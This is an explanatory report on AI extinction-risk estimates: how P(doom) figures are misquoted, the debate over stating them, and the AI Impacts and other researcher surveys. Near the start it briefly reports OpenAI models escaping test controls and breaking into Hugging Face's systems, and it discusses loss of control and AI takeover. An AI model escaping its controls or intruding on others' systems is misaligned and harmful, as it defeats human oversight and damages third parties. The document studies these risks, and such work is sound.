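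Coxon's most quoted line was that AI's own builders "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade", but he gave no probability. Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI systems act in line with human goals), replied that Coxon was correct and wrote, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." In his view Anthropic was making a sincere effort, but it still lacked a plan for aligning superintelligent systems. Maxwell (2026) reported in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* that Hubinger considers the risk from existing models low, so his estimate is mostly about systems that nobody has built yet.

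The exchange came two months after OpenAI models had escaped the controls on a cybersecurity test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI start-up. Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* reports that Coxon said in an interview that incidents of this kind had helped prompt him to speak out. The security specialists Hall consulted were more cautious about what the break-ins meant. Artem Dinaburg of Trail of Bits called them mainly security incidents and thought better security practice was the more attainable remedy, though he would not predict the future and considered alignment a much harder problem than security. Nidhi Aggarwal of HackerOne worried about large numbers of agents working together. Such incidents show that current models can get past weak barriers, but they are only indirect evidence about extinction, which would require far greater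 abilities and the failure of every later defence.

Others went further than Hubinger. Darren Jones, a former British Treasury minister, called for an international treaty on superintelligence. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Christiano now saw "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". On 16 September, 42 mathematicians who are Fellows of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, wrote to its president to say that the speed of AI development was seriously worrying.

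### How figures change in retelling

Press articles soon shortened Hubinger's ten-year period to about four years. The title of Chen (2026), *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, published two days after the resignation, attributed Hubinger's number to Coxon and combined it with Coxon's deadline, although the article itself reported Hubinger's words correctly. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quoted Hubinger's post in full but a few lines later described it as a greater than 10% chance that AI would destroy humanity "by 2030". The same deadline appears in the headline of The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026), which then asks whether its author should invest in a pension.

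The error probably comes from the word "decade". Coxon's "end of the decade" means about 2030, while Hubinger's "next decade" runs to 2036. If the yearly risk were constant, a 10% chance over ten years would mean about 4.4% by the end of 2030, so the error would more than double the risk by that date. It would inflate the risk even more if Hubinger expects most of the danger late in the period.

The outcome attached to a figure can also change when others report it. Axios quoted Amodei in September 2025 as giving "a 25% chance that things go really, really badly". That could include a dictatorship maintained by AI or an engineered pandemic, as well as extinction. Shendruk defined P(doom) as the probability that AI causes human extinction and then listed Amodei at 10–25%. Scribner's wording, "a catastrophic outcome", was closer to the original.

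Hinton has given two figures, so people can cite whichever suits them. *In partial defence of p(doom)*, another LessWrong post, cites only the higher one, describing it as a more than 50% chance that AI will kill everyone. His lower figure, 10–20%, allows for other experts' views.

Small changes in wording also alter the claim. Maxwell's summary says that AI could kill everyone "without proper safeguards", a condition absent from Hubinger's post. Where Hubinger wrote "not clearly on track" to a plan, Stanciuc wrote that the company "is not on a path to finding one". The CBS News headline *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* combines a probability with the word "could". Read literally, a 10% chance that AI *could* kill everyone is a claim about AI's future capabilities, and it is weaker than a 10% chance that it *will*. Most readers probably treat the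 two as equivalent, and Hubinger's own post did not separate them, using "could" in one sentence and ">10%" in the next.

### Who gains from a high or a low number

Many people dismissed the September warnings as marketing. Shendruk thought it "a safe bet" that someone benefits when AI insiders talk about extinction, and argued that such talk draws attention away from present harms such as deepfake fraud. A company that says its product could end the world is certainly advertising the product's power. But statements that go against the speaker's interests usually deserve more weight than self-serving ones. Coxon gave up his job and left the industry, and Hubinger told the public that his employer had no plan yet for its hardest safety problem. Hall wrote that no public relations team would have approved the post.

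Employees also have reasons to understate the risk. Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers tone down their language for the press but express fear in private. Nanda's video was one of a set that Palisade Research, an AI safety nonprofit, collected from current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The Jerusalem Post reported that the participants called their concerns sincere and said the laboratories celebrated people who build new models more than people who urge caution. The same story reported that Anthropic planned to warn investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" when it sold shares to the public. Companies have legal reasons to tell investors about every risk they can think of, so the warning is weak evidence of what Anthropic's leaders believe.

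Campaigners and sceptics have interests of their own. Palisade exists to warn about AI, and people who shared its worries were probably more willing to be filmed. Yudkowsky has a book to promote and an institute whose donors fear catastrophe. LeCun runs an AI company that strict regulation could hurt. Newspaper columnists, whether alarmed or scornful, need readers.

The mathematicians tried to avoid the problem by excluding people with ties to the industry. Terence Tao, one of the world's best-known mathematicians, supported their letter but could not sign it because he had collaborated with AI companies. Green (2026), in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, a guest post on Tao's blog, presents the letter as an answer to the charge of hype, because mathematicians can see the pace of progress for themselves. That is a good reason to trust them on the pace,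 but it gives them no special knowledge of whether a very capable system would kill people. They also have a personal stake, since AI now threatens their profession.

### The case against the numbers

Sincere people can still give meaningless figures. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) made the most detailed argument that governments should give these figures no weight. They argue that a state should not restrict people's freedom because of a number it cannot justify to them, though they do not object to forecasting as an academic exercise. They see only three ways a forecaster could justify such a number to a sceptic.

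Induction means estimating a risk from past cases. A car insurer, for example, looks at accidents among similar drivers, who form a reference class. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that choosing a reference class always takes some judgement, even for political events. But the classes people have proposed for AI, such as animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, provide no information about whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

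Deducing a risk requires a theory. Astronomers have never observed an asteroid impact that ended a civilisation, but they can extrapolate the frequency of large impacts from the thousands of small ones they have observed. They can also use physics and data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and destroy agriculture. No equivalent theory exists for AI. Some researchers have tried to estimate how much computing AGI would need by comparing it with the brain, but even a correct answer would not show whether people could control the result. Breaking the risk into steps does not remove the difficulty, because somebody still has to judge how likely each step is.

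That leaves subjective judgement backed by a track record. A sceptic might trust an unexplained forecast from someone who has often been right. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* notes that a superforecaster, someone with a top record in forecasting tournaments, earns trust through hundreds of forecasts that people can check. Nobody has such a record for events like human extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor add that skill at predicting elections would not make anyone believe an unsupported forecast of an alien landing.

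They also argue that ordinary scoring can't reveal a habit of exaggerating rare risks. Suppose forecaster F always gives each event its true probability, and forecaster G does the same but never goes below a floor ε of 1%. Their forecasts differ only for the fraction ε of events whose true probability is below the floor. The logarithmic rule scores a forecaster by the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. Under this rule, F's average lead is of order ε on those events and ε² over all events. The scores also vary by luck, with a variance of about 0.1, so the average over N forecasts has a random error of about √(0.1/N). For F's lead to stand out from that error, N has to be of order 1/ε⁴, or 100 million. Under the Brier score, which uses the squared gap between forecast and outcome, N has to be of order 1/ε⁶, or a trillion.

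Those totals depend heavily on the set-up, in which F and G forecast different events covering the whole range of probabilities. If both answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out, and about 100,000 forecasts would be enough under the logarithmic rule. Only about 1,000 of those would concern events below 1%, so a test made up entirely of rare events could be far shorter. Gross exaggeration is even easier to detect. Suppose a forecaster gives 1% to each of 300 independent events and none of them happens. If the forecasts were right, there would be only about a 5% chance of that result. Researchers can therefore detect overestimates of rare risks in general, but they don't have a supply of rare events that resemble AI extinction, which is again the reference class problem.

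Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that published figures are too high. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting, and in some circles a high P(doom) shows commitment to the cause. They deliberately leave out reasons for underestimation because they think anyone who wants to restrict AI bears the burden of proof. That principle is reasonable for limiting state power, but it has no bearing on whether the true risk is high or low. They also hold that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. One reader commented on their essay that if the forecasts are so unreliable, nobody can be confident in that claim either.

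In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (2026), the software engineer Jake Gold argues that when the public hears "10%" from the head of alignment science at Anthropic, they assume an expert has measured something. He contrasts this with epidemiologists during the COVID-19 pandemic, who had earlier outbreaks and known biological mechanisms to work from. He would like insiders to describe the dangers without giving a percentage. Gold also points to the short careers of Hubinger and Coxon, but that argument is weaker because Hinton and Bengio have worked on AI for decades and give figures at least as high as Hubinger's, although they have no more data on extinction than he does.

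In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist Tim Harford (2026) is more interested in what the numbers are for. He recalls that the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock made pundits accountable by having them define an event, set a deadline and wait. Waiting is a poor test when the event is the death of all humans. Harford notes that people also make predictions as small talk, to attract attention or to build a reputation. Even an accurate number may not help. He describes planners at a mainframe manufacturer who carefully forecast world demand for computing power but did not consider whether customers would want it in mainframes or in laptops and games consoles. Similarly, a government that knew P(doom) was exactly 10% would still not know whether to guard against engineered viruses, runaway software or a military coup.

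Yudkowsky dislikes the numbers too, although he is close to certain of doom. In the thread reproduced in *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, he complains that people with the same figure may have wildly different models of what will happen, that most have no training in calibration, and that people now use the number like a star sign. He would rather ask what minimum policy would prevent extinction. Commenters objected that this question is no clearer, since it doesn't specify whose policy or how small the remaining risk must be for extinction to count as prevented.

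### Replies in defence of stating a number

Decisions about AI require some weighting of the risk, even if nobody writes it down, and a very rough number can be enough. Suppose a safeguard costs 1 unit and would halve the probability, P, of a catastrophe that would cost 100 units. The safeguard is worth buying if P × 0.5 × 100 is greater than 1, which means P is above 2%. A minister who rejects it because of its cost is acting as if P were below 2%. Someone who puts P at 10% and someone who puts it at 25% would both buy the safeguard, so they don't need to settle their disagreement, but someone who puts it at 0.01% would refuse.

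Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that governments should choose policies that help across the whole range of estimates, including when the risk is negligible. That is good advice where such policies exist, but it can't settle whether to adopt an expensive policy such as a pause in AI development. Their warning about very large losses is more convincing. If the loss from the catastrophe in the example were a million units instead of 100, the safeguard would be worth buying at any risk above two in a million. Once people treat extinction as an almost infinite loss, nearly any probability justifies nearly any measure, so the forecast no longer constrains the decision.

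Leaving out numbers does not remove the disagreement either. *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman, 2024), a direct reply by an employee of the forecasting site Metaculus, cites a study in which 23 NATO officers interpreted phrases such as "probably" and "little chance" very differently. Christiano gave a 22% chance of AI takeover in 2023, and in 2026 he spoke of "meaningful risk" of losing control very soon. A reader can't tell from that phrase whether his estimate rose. But people can interpret numbers differently too. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, gave a P(doom) of 15% and considered this a sign of her optimism about technology, which bewildered experts.

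A stated number can also be challenged, as one of Hickman's own examples shows. She imagines a sceptic who puts the probability of human extinction from AI at one in a million and gives a 1% chance to a huge AI-enabled cyberattack that blacks out the United States for a day. She suggests that after such an attack, the sceptic might move to one in a thousand. But a sceptic with consistent beliefs could not move that far. Even if every path to extinction included the attack, the new probability could be at most one in a million divided by 1%, which is one in ten thousand. Nobody could have found this mistake if she had written only that the sceptic would go from "hardly worried" to "somewhat worried".

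This kind of check can show that beliefs are consistent, but not that they are true. Hickman's evidence that forecasts can track events comes from a question whose outcome is now known. The Metaculus forecast of a Russian invasion of Ukraine rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, and the invasion began on 24 February. She also suggests looking at who has been right about shorter-range AI developments, which is sensible but doesn't test the step from AI progress to extinction.

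*In partial defence of p(doom)* makes the more modest case that the number is a way to open a conversation. Its author gives about 80% but admits to being badly calibrated. Someone who answers below 1% should be asked different follow-up questions from someone who answers 80%, and the useful part is their explanation of why they chose that number. This would answer much of Harford's objection, provided that people do ask for the explanation.

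In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology takes a middle position: he would keep the numbers but report ignorance separately. He imagines a six-sided die of which you have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. From those three sides, you might put the probability of rolling a star at 1/3. But you know only that at least one of the six sides has a star, so your "belief" in a star is 1/6. The three hidden sides might all have stars, so its "plausibility" is 4/6. The gap between belief and plausibility represents your ignorance.

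For AI risk, an expert would give three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that catastrophe will happen, certainty that it will not, and ignorance. An expert who answers 0.25, 0.75 and 0 claims to understand the problem fully, while one who answers 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996 claims to know almost nothing. Both would report a P(doom) of 25%, because in each case the first number is a quarter of the first two combined. A policymaker would have more reason to pay for research after hearing the second expert. But the method gives no rule for how much precaution to take in the meantime, and the three numbers are as subjective as a single P(doom).

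### Timothy Gowers reasons towards a view

In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician and 1998 Fields Medallist Timothy Gowers examines the arguments. He admits that he had avoided the subject, partly because he feared the moral obligations that might follow. He asks whether, if he came to believe in a 30% chance of extinction within five years, he could look his young grandson in the face without making a big effort to reduce the risk.

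Gowers describes the debate as a set of layers. The bottom layer holds the objections that occur to people at once, the next holds the standard replies, the one above that holds answers to those replies, and so on. In January 2025 he recorded a three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky, which was never released. Gowers mainly argued that an AI could not want to kill anyone unless it had wants, and that it was far from clear it would have any. He now places most of what he said in the bottom layer. He writes that people who dismiss the risk on such grounds should at least know that replies exist and that they need answers to them.

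Gowers later examined more of the argument. In 2026 Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won a Fields Medal himself, left mathematical research for AI safety and invited Gowers to advise a new institute. Gowers accepted because he did not know how worried to be and the stakes were high. He notes that if mathematicians could cut the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save over eight million lives in expectation. He read Nate Soares and Yudkowsky's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* within 24 hours and found it better than reviews had led him to expect.

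Gowers says he is far too uncertain to persuade anyone of a particular position, and he does not claim to be original. His reading also leaned towards one side, because the book that helped him organise his thoughts was written by people whose estimates are near the top of the range. But he sets out which objections he started with and which replies swayed him, so a reader who disagrees can find the step they reject, which they cannot do with the bare percentages from Amodei and Nanda.

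## Surveys of AI researchers and AI safety specialists

Lists of famous people's P(doom)s mix different outcomes and deadlines, and journalists decide who appears on them. Survey organisers can avoid both problems by inviting a defined group and asking everyone the same questions. Survey results still depend on who replies, how they interpret the questions and how the organisers combine thousands of answers into one date.

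In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked experts when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive, defining it as a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median respondent gave it a 50% chance of arriving around 2040–2050 and a 90% chance of arriving by 2075. AI Impacts sets a higher bar for HLMI, requiring machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

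### How AI Impacts turns answers into a date

AI Impacts ran its Expert Survey on Progress in AI in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. For the 2023 round, it wrote to all of the roughly 20,000 people it could reach who had published in the previous year at one of six leading venues (the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the journal JMLR). The earlier rounds covered only NeurIPS and ICML.

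The invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. AI Impacts also announced the survey in advance, sent many reminders and paid people to take part. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, explained these choices in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025 and mentioned sending $50 to each of 2,000 people. The survey received responses from 2,778 researchers, about 15% of those AI Impacts contacted.

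To keep the survey short, AI Impacts showed most questions to a random 5% to 50% of respondents. In 2023, 1,714 people gave dates for HLMI and 774 gave dates for full automation of labour (FAOL), the matching milestone for occupations. Random assignment also lets AI Impacts test how wording affects answers. If two random groups see different wordings of a question and their answers differ by more than chance would explain, the wording must be responsible.

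Each respondent gave three estimates for a milestone. Half the respondents received fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and gave the number of years until the milestone would be that likely. The other half received fixed numbers of years and gave the probability that the milestone would be feasible by then. The table shows the median answers from 2023, as listed in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), a reanalysis of the data.

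| Question | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 50% | 10% |

For HLMI, the typical respondent given fixed probabilities reached a 50% chance after 20 years, while the typical respondent given fixed years reached it after 40. Grace and colleagues found the same factor of two in the combined forecasts, which reached 50% after 17 years with fixed probabilities and 34 with fixed years. Fixed years had also produced later dates in the previous rounds. Nobody knows which format is more accurate, so Grace and colleagues weight them equally.

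Combining the formats requires a full curve for each person, showing the probability that the milestone has arrived by any given year. Grace and colleagues fit a gamma distribution, a standard family of curves that starts at zero and can have a long tail of late dates. Two adjustable numbers set its shape and scale. If someone gives the median HLMI answers of 5, 20 and 50 years for probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90%, a gamma curve that passes through 50% at 20 years can also reach 10% at about 5 years and 90% at about 53, missing only the last answer, by about three years.

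The last step is to average everyone's curves, year by year. If three people give HLMI a 90%, 20% and 10% chance of arriving by 2040, the combined forecast for 2040 is 40%. The headline date is the year in which this average reaches 50%. Averaging people's dates instead would give a meaningless result, because a few respondents entered enormous numbers. For the number of years until a 50% chance of FAOL, the mean answer was about 784,000 and the median was 70.

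### Results since 2016

| Round | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | Later than 2116 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

*What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) first reported the 2022 HLMI date as 2059, and later corrections to the code and data moved it by a year. The combined forecast barely changed between 2016 and 2022, then fell by 13 years between 2022 and 2023, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. The difference between the two question formats can't explain this fall, since AI Impacts used both formats each time. Even the later of the two 2023 forecasts, at 34 years, was sooner than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years.

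Forecasts for particular tasks moved much less. Of the 32 tasks included in both surveys, the expected date moved earlier for 21 and later for 11, with an average change of one year. This is partly because respondents already expected most of the tasks within about ten years, so those dates could not move much earlier. But the small change also suggests that the 13-year shift came more from a new general impression of AI than from respondents revising in detail what they expected it to do next.

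The 50% date also does not show how much probability respondents gave to early arrival. The 2023 forecast was a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 10% chance of FAOL by 2037.

AI Impacts asked each respondent one of three versions, assigned at random, of a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The first version covered any such outcome from future AI advances, the second set a deadline of 100 years, and the third covered only cases in which people fail to control advanced AI. The median estimate was 5% for the first two and 10% for the third, while the means ranged from roughly 14% to 20%.

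Those medians cannot all be right. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction or disempowerment, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. The answers could be inconsistent without any individual contradicting themselves, because different people answered each version of the question. Describing a specific way for the catastrophe to happen may have made it easier to imagine. Whatever the cause, the inconsistency is a reason not to treat the difference between 5% and 10% in this survey as meaningful.

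Nearly everyone also divided 100% among possible long-run outcomes of HLMI, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for "extremely bad" was again 5%. AI Impacts reports that between a third and a half of respondents gave it 10% or more, depending on which of the four questions they answered. About 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but 48% of this group gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Among those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one.

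AI Impacts ran the fourth round in December 2024, with 1,580 respondents, and published the report, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026. The 2023 round was much larger, so the report must be mistaken in calling this one the largest survey of AI researchers at the time. The report's subtitle, "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", suggests that arrival dates moved earlier again, but at least one forecast moved later. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, gives the researchers' median date for AI solving a major open problem in mathematics as about 2054, compared with about 2050 in the 2023 round. The answers were 21 months old at publication, so they reflect opinion before most of the recent progress.

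### Why "every task" and "every occupation" are decades apart

In all three rounds from 2016 to 2023, researchers put FAOL more than 60 years later than HLMI, although the two milestones are nearly the same. Respondents may have pictured physical work only when they thought about occupations. Grace and colleagues also suggest several differences between the questions that could contribute to the gap.

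Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science continues "without major negative disruption". People answering about FAOL could therefore allow for wars or other disasters that hold back research. This probably explains some of the gap, but it could explain all of it only if respondents expected disruptions severe enough to delay AI by decades.

Respondents may also have read FAOL as a question about when employers would actually replace all workers. The instructions were to consider feasibility and ignore adoption, but the phrase "full automation of labor" suggests an economy without workers, and people who answer quickly may rely on the phrase rather than the instructions.

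The order of the questions may also be a cause. Before giving a date for FAOL, people estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to become automatable. This reminded them of a hard case just before they were asked about FAOL, which requires every occupation to be automatable. People asked about HLMI had no such reminder, so they may have imagined a generally capable machine without considering the hardest task.

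The occupations respondents named also count against the idea that FAOL seems distant mainly because people associate jobs with physical work. Computer and mathematical occupations received the most answers (91), followed by the sciences (77), healthcare practitioners and technicians (56), and then management and the arts. Healthcare involves plenty of physical work, but construction and repair did not make the top five. Many AI researchers apparently think that jobs like their own will be among the last to be automated, which may reflect real knowledge of how hard those jobs are, or some professional pride.

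AI Impacts could test the effect of question order by asking one random group about FAOL without the preceding questions. Until someone does, there is no good reason to treat either date as researchers' true view. Adamczewski found that others have reported the HLMI date far more widely than the FAOL date, so the public mostly hears the earlier one. In her first report on the 2022 round, Grace acknowledged that the HLMI forecast "biasedly" left out the FAOL answers.

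### What the reanalysis changes

Adamczewski's reanalysis tests how much the 2023 dates depend on choices the organisers made after the answers came in. He first examines the gamma distributions fitted to each person's three answers. A gamma distribution has two adjustable numbers, so it can match two of the answers exactly but usually not all three. In the worst 15% of cases, one answer has almost no influence on the curve. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years (odds of 9 to 1), but the fitted curve was above 99.9% by then (about 7,000 to 1).

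The cause is the rule for choosing the best curve. If p₁, p₂ and p₃ are a respondent's three probabilities and q₁, q₂ and q₃ are the curve's probabilities at the same dates, Grace and colleagues minimise the sum of the squared gaps:

(p₁ − q₁)² + (p₂ − q₂)² + (p₃ − q₃)²

Under this rule, a gap between 90% and 99.9% counts no more than a gap between 50% and 59.9%, though it is a much larger change in the odds. Adamczewski recommends the log loss, which adds up −[p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q)] over the three answers, where p is the respondent's probability and q is the curve's. That sum grows without limit as q approaches 100% while p stays at 90%, which keeps the fitted curve away from 100%. In his own analysis, he avoids the problem by using flexible curves that pass through all three points. But this correction hardly changes the combined forecast, because the errors in thousands of individual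 curves mostly cancel out in the average.

The choice of average matters much more. Suppose a fifth of respondents give FAOL almost no chance before 2800. The mean probability can't rise much above 80% before then, even if everyone else is certain. The median doesn't depend on how extreme that fifth is, so it can pass 80% centuries earlier. For dates in the near future, a few people with very short timelines raise the mean well above the typical answer. Using the mean therefore spreads the combined forecast over a wider range of dates.

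Adamczewski uses the median and merges the HLMI and FAOL answers into one forecast of when machines could automate "all tasks or occupations". The table compares his result with those of the earlier method.

| Forecast | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, mean of gamma curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, mean of gamma curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL merged, median of flexible curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

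The same answers can thus support a headline date of 2047, 2073 or 2110 (Adamczewski's figure for FAOL, slightly earlier than the published 2116). Adamczewski does not present 2073 as the correct one. He has only moderate confidence that merging the two questions is an improvement, and very low confidence that the median is better than the mean. If people understood the two questions differently, 2073 is a compromise that may not be a good answer to either.

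He also considered a third way of averaging, the geometric mean of odds, which gives more weight to extreme forecasts. If two people answer 1% and 10%, the ordinary mean is 5.5% and the geometric mean of odds is 3.2%. If the first answer drops to 0.1%, the ordinary mean falls only to 5.05%, but the geometric mean of odds falls to 1%. Such a large drop makes sense only if the person who gives 0.1% has good reasons for such confidence. The method also fails on these data because many fitted curves are practically at 0% or 100% in a given year, and a single 0% makes the whole group's forecast zero.

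His most secure finding is that researchers disagree widely. A quarter of them put the probability of automation by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%. For FAOL by 2080 or 2100, answers cluster near 0% and near 100%, so any average falls between the clusters, where there are few answers. Researchers seem to underestimate this disagreement. When AI Impacts asked 671 respondents how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the date of HLMI, only 10% answered "a lot".

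### Do the people who reply represent the field?

One commenter on Grace's summary of the survey results, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), objected that many AI researchers are not very worried about AI and may never have opened the survey. If so, the answers of the 15% who replied would exaggerate the field's concern.

Grace replies in the FAQ that a 15% response rate is normal for a survey of this kind. She cites an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26% and surveys with more than 20,000 invitations could expect about 10%. This rebuts the criticism that AI Impacts did a poor job, but the results could still be biased. Nearly six times as many people did not reply as did, so the median for everyone invited would depend mostly on their unknown answers.

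Her evidence that the two groups are similar is more useful:

- Of the people who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, and respondents answered about 96% of the ordinary questions they saw. If extinction questions put sceptics off, more of them should have left when those questions appeared.
- About 15% of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any. They could see at most three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction.
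- Only 10.3% of respondents had a particular interest in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, so committed AI safety researchers were a small minority.
- Among respondents who had given those impacts little or very little thought, the median risk of extinction or disempowerment was still 5%.

The last result is strong evidence that worried specialists did not produce the 5% median by volunteering in large numbers. But it is also a reason to put less trust in the survey as expert judgment. If people who barely remember considering the subject give the same median as everyone else, 5% may be what an educated person writes when a catastrophe seems unlikely but not absurd.

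AI Impacts also compared respondents with people who did not reply. Women responded at about 66% of the average rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they made up only about a tenth of the researchers invited. People with a first degree from Asia responded at 84% of the average rate. Those who did respond expected HLMI 11 years sooner than other respondents and gave higher risks, so correcting for their lower response rate would make the results slightly more alarming. AI Impacts could compare only traits it could look up, which do not include a researcher's opinion of extinction risk.

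### Do the questions inflate the answers?

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports a different criticism, that the wording of the extinction questions and the survey's background raise the estimates. The article connects the survey with effective altruism, a movement that aims to do as much good as possible with limited resources and increasingly focuses on AI as an existential threat. Critics of the movement argue that this focus draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and loss of privacy.

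Grace thinks it unlikely that AI Impacts shaped the survey to please its funders. She writes that money for this work has been easy to find, and that it would be odd to spend $100,000 on reducing bias and then feel obliged to reintroduce it. On the order of topics, she points out that half the respondents answered questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before any question mentioned extinction.

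Neither reply settles whether the questions themselves raise the numbers. Someone who had never considered extinction may infer from a serious question about it that 0% would be a careless answer. Similarly, in the question about long-run outcomes, a respondent may put a few per cent in the "extremely bad" box for completeness. Grace's FAQ also discusses the possibility that people who rarely use probabilities write 5% when they mean something far smaller, such as 0.01%. This could explain many of the 5% answers, but it is a less plausible reason for a third to a half of respondents giving 10% or more.

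AI researchers have no special training in forecasting, as Grace and colleagues acknowledge. Some answers suggest that respondents misunderstood the questions or rushed. When AI Impacts asked how much slower progress would have been with half as much funding, computing or other inputs, implausibly many said the cut would have made no difference or would have stopped progress entirely.

Grace calls the forecasts rough estimates and gives two reasons to collect them anyway. First, policy always relies on guesses about the future, and the guesses of thousands of informed people are often better than those of whoever is in charge. Second, the survey disproves the common claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. The second reason is stronger because it holds even if the forecasts are inaccurate, as long as respondents answered sincerely.

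### "What worries you most about AI?"

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) seems to reach a different conclusion. The team, at University College London, surveyed AI researchers to see whether the public debate, with its extreme promises and threats, reflected their views. According to Tech Brew (2025), which covered an early version of the paper, 54% of the 4,260 respondents thought AI had more benefits than risks, 33% thought the two were about equal and 9% thought the risks were greater. The team collected these answers in the summer of 2024, before the release of the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

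The researchers also answered an open question, "What worries you most about AI?", and the team sorted thousands of replies by hand. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* concludes that existential threat is not most researchers' main worry.

This is compatible with the AI Impacts results. A researcher can put extinction at 5% and still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. An open question shows what comes to mind first without suggesting extinction to anyone, but it can't show what probability people would give to a risk they didn't mention. AI Impacts' respondents were similarly optimistic, with 68% thinking good outcomes more likely than bad ones.

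The London survey was 53% larger than AI Impacts' 2023 round, but its sample was probably less representative. Grace notes that only 4% of invitees replied, that the team chose the survey population in a way outsiders cannot check, and that it apparently excluded 20% of completed surveys. She is defending a rival survey, but the low response rate is still a weakness, and anyone who rejects AI Impacts' results because its 15% response rate is too low has more reason to doubt the London survey.

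### Leaders of the AI safety field

People who work on existential risk full time give much higher estimates. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small invitation-only meeting, surveyed the leaders and thinkers due to attend. Fifty-nine of them agreed to make their answers public.

| | AI researchers, 2023 | Safety leaders, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 2,778 | 59 |
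| Catastrophe | Extinction or similar disempowerment, caused by AI | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, from any cause, before 2100 |
| Median probability | 5% or 10%, depending on wording | 25% |
| Mean probability | Roughly 14% to 20% | 34% |
| AI milestone | Machines better and cheaper at every task | AI able to automate over 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy |
| Date for a 50% chance | 2047 | 2033 |

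The leaders' individual answers on catastrophe ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine of the 59 gave 70% or more. The 25% median is not an estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone, because the question did not mention AI or define "disempowerment". Read strictly, it also covered nuclear war and engineered pandemics. One respondent put the chance of extinction below 10% and considered permanent disempowerment much more likely, though not necessarily bad. Another did not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it.

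The 14-year difference in dates also depends on which questions are compared. The 2033 figure is the median of the years in which individual leaders' probability of AGI reached 50%. The nearest equivalent from 2023 is the median answer to the HLMI question with fixed probabilities, which was 20 years, or about 2043. That puts the two groups only ten years apart. But the leaders' definition of AGI concerned jobs, as FAOL does, and the median answer to the matching FAOL question was 70 years, or about 2093. The leaders' milestone is easier because it requires only 90% of jobs instead of all of them, but the last tenth seems unlikely to account for a 60-year difference.

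The dates of the surveys explain some of the difference too, because AI improved a great deal between October 2023 and February 2026. Selection explains more, because people who think AI is harmless, or AGI a century away, seldom make a career of preventing AI catastrophe, and the organisers would have little reason to invite them. One critic of the survey objected that the organisers had chosen people partly for shared ideas, recommended essays by central figures in the group and then polled everyone. An organiser agreed that the meeting selected for people who take existential risk seriously, but thought that many had answered before reading the essays, and pointed out that attendees' votes had decided which essays were most prominent.

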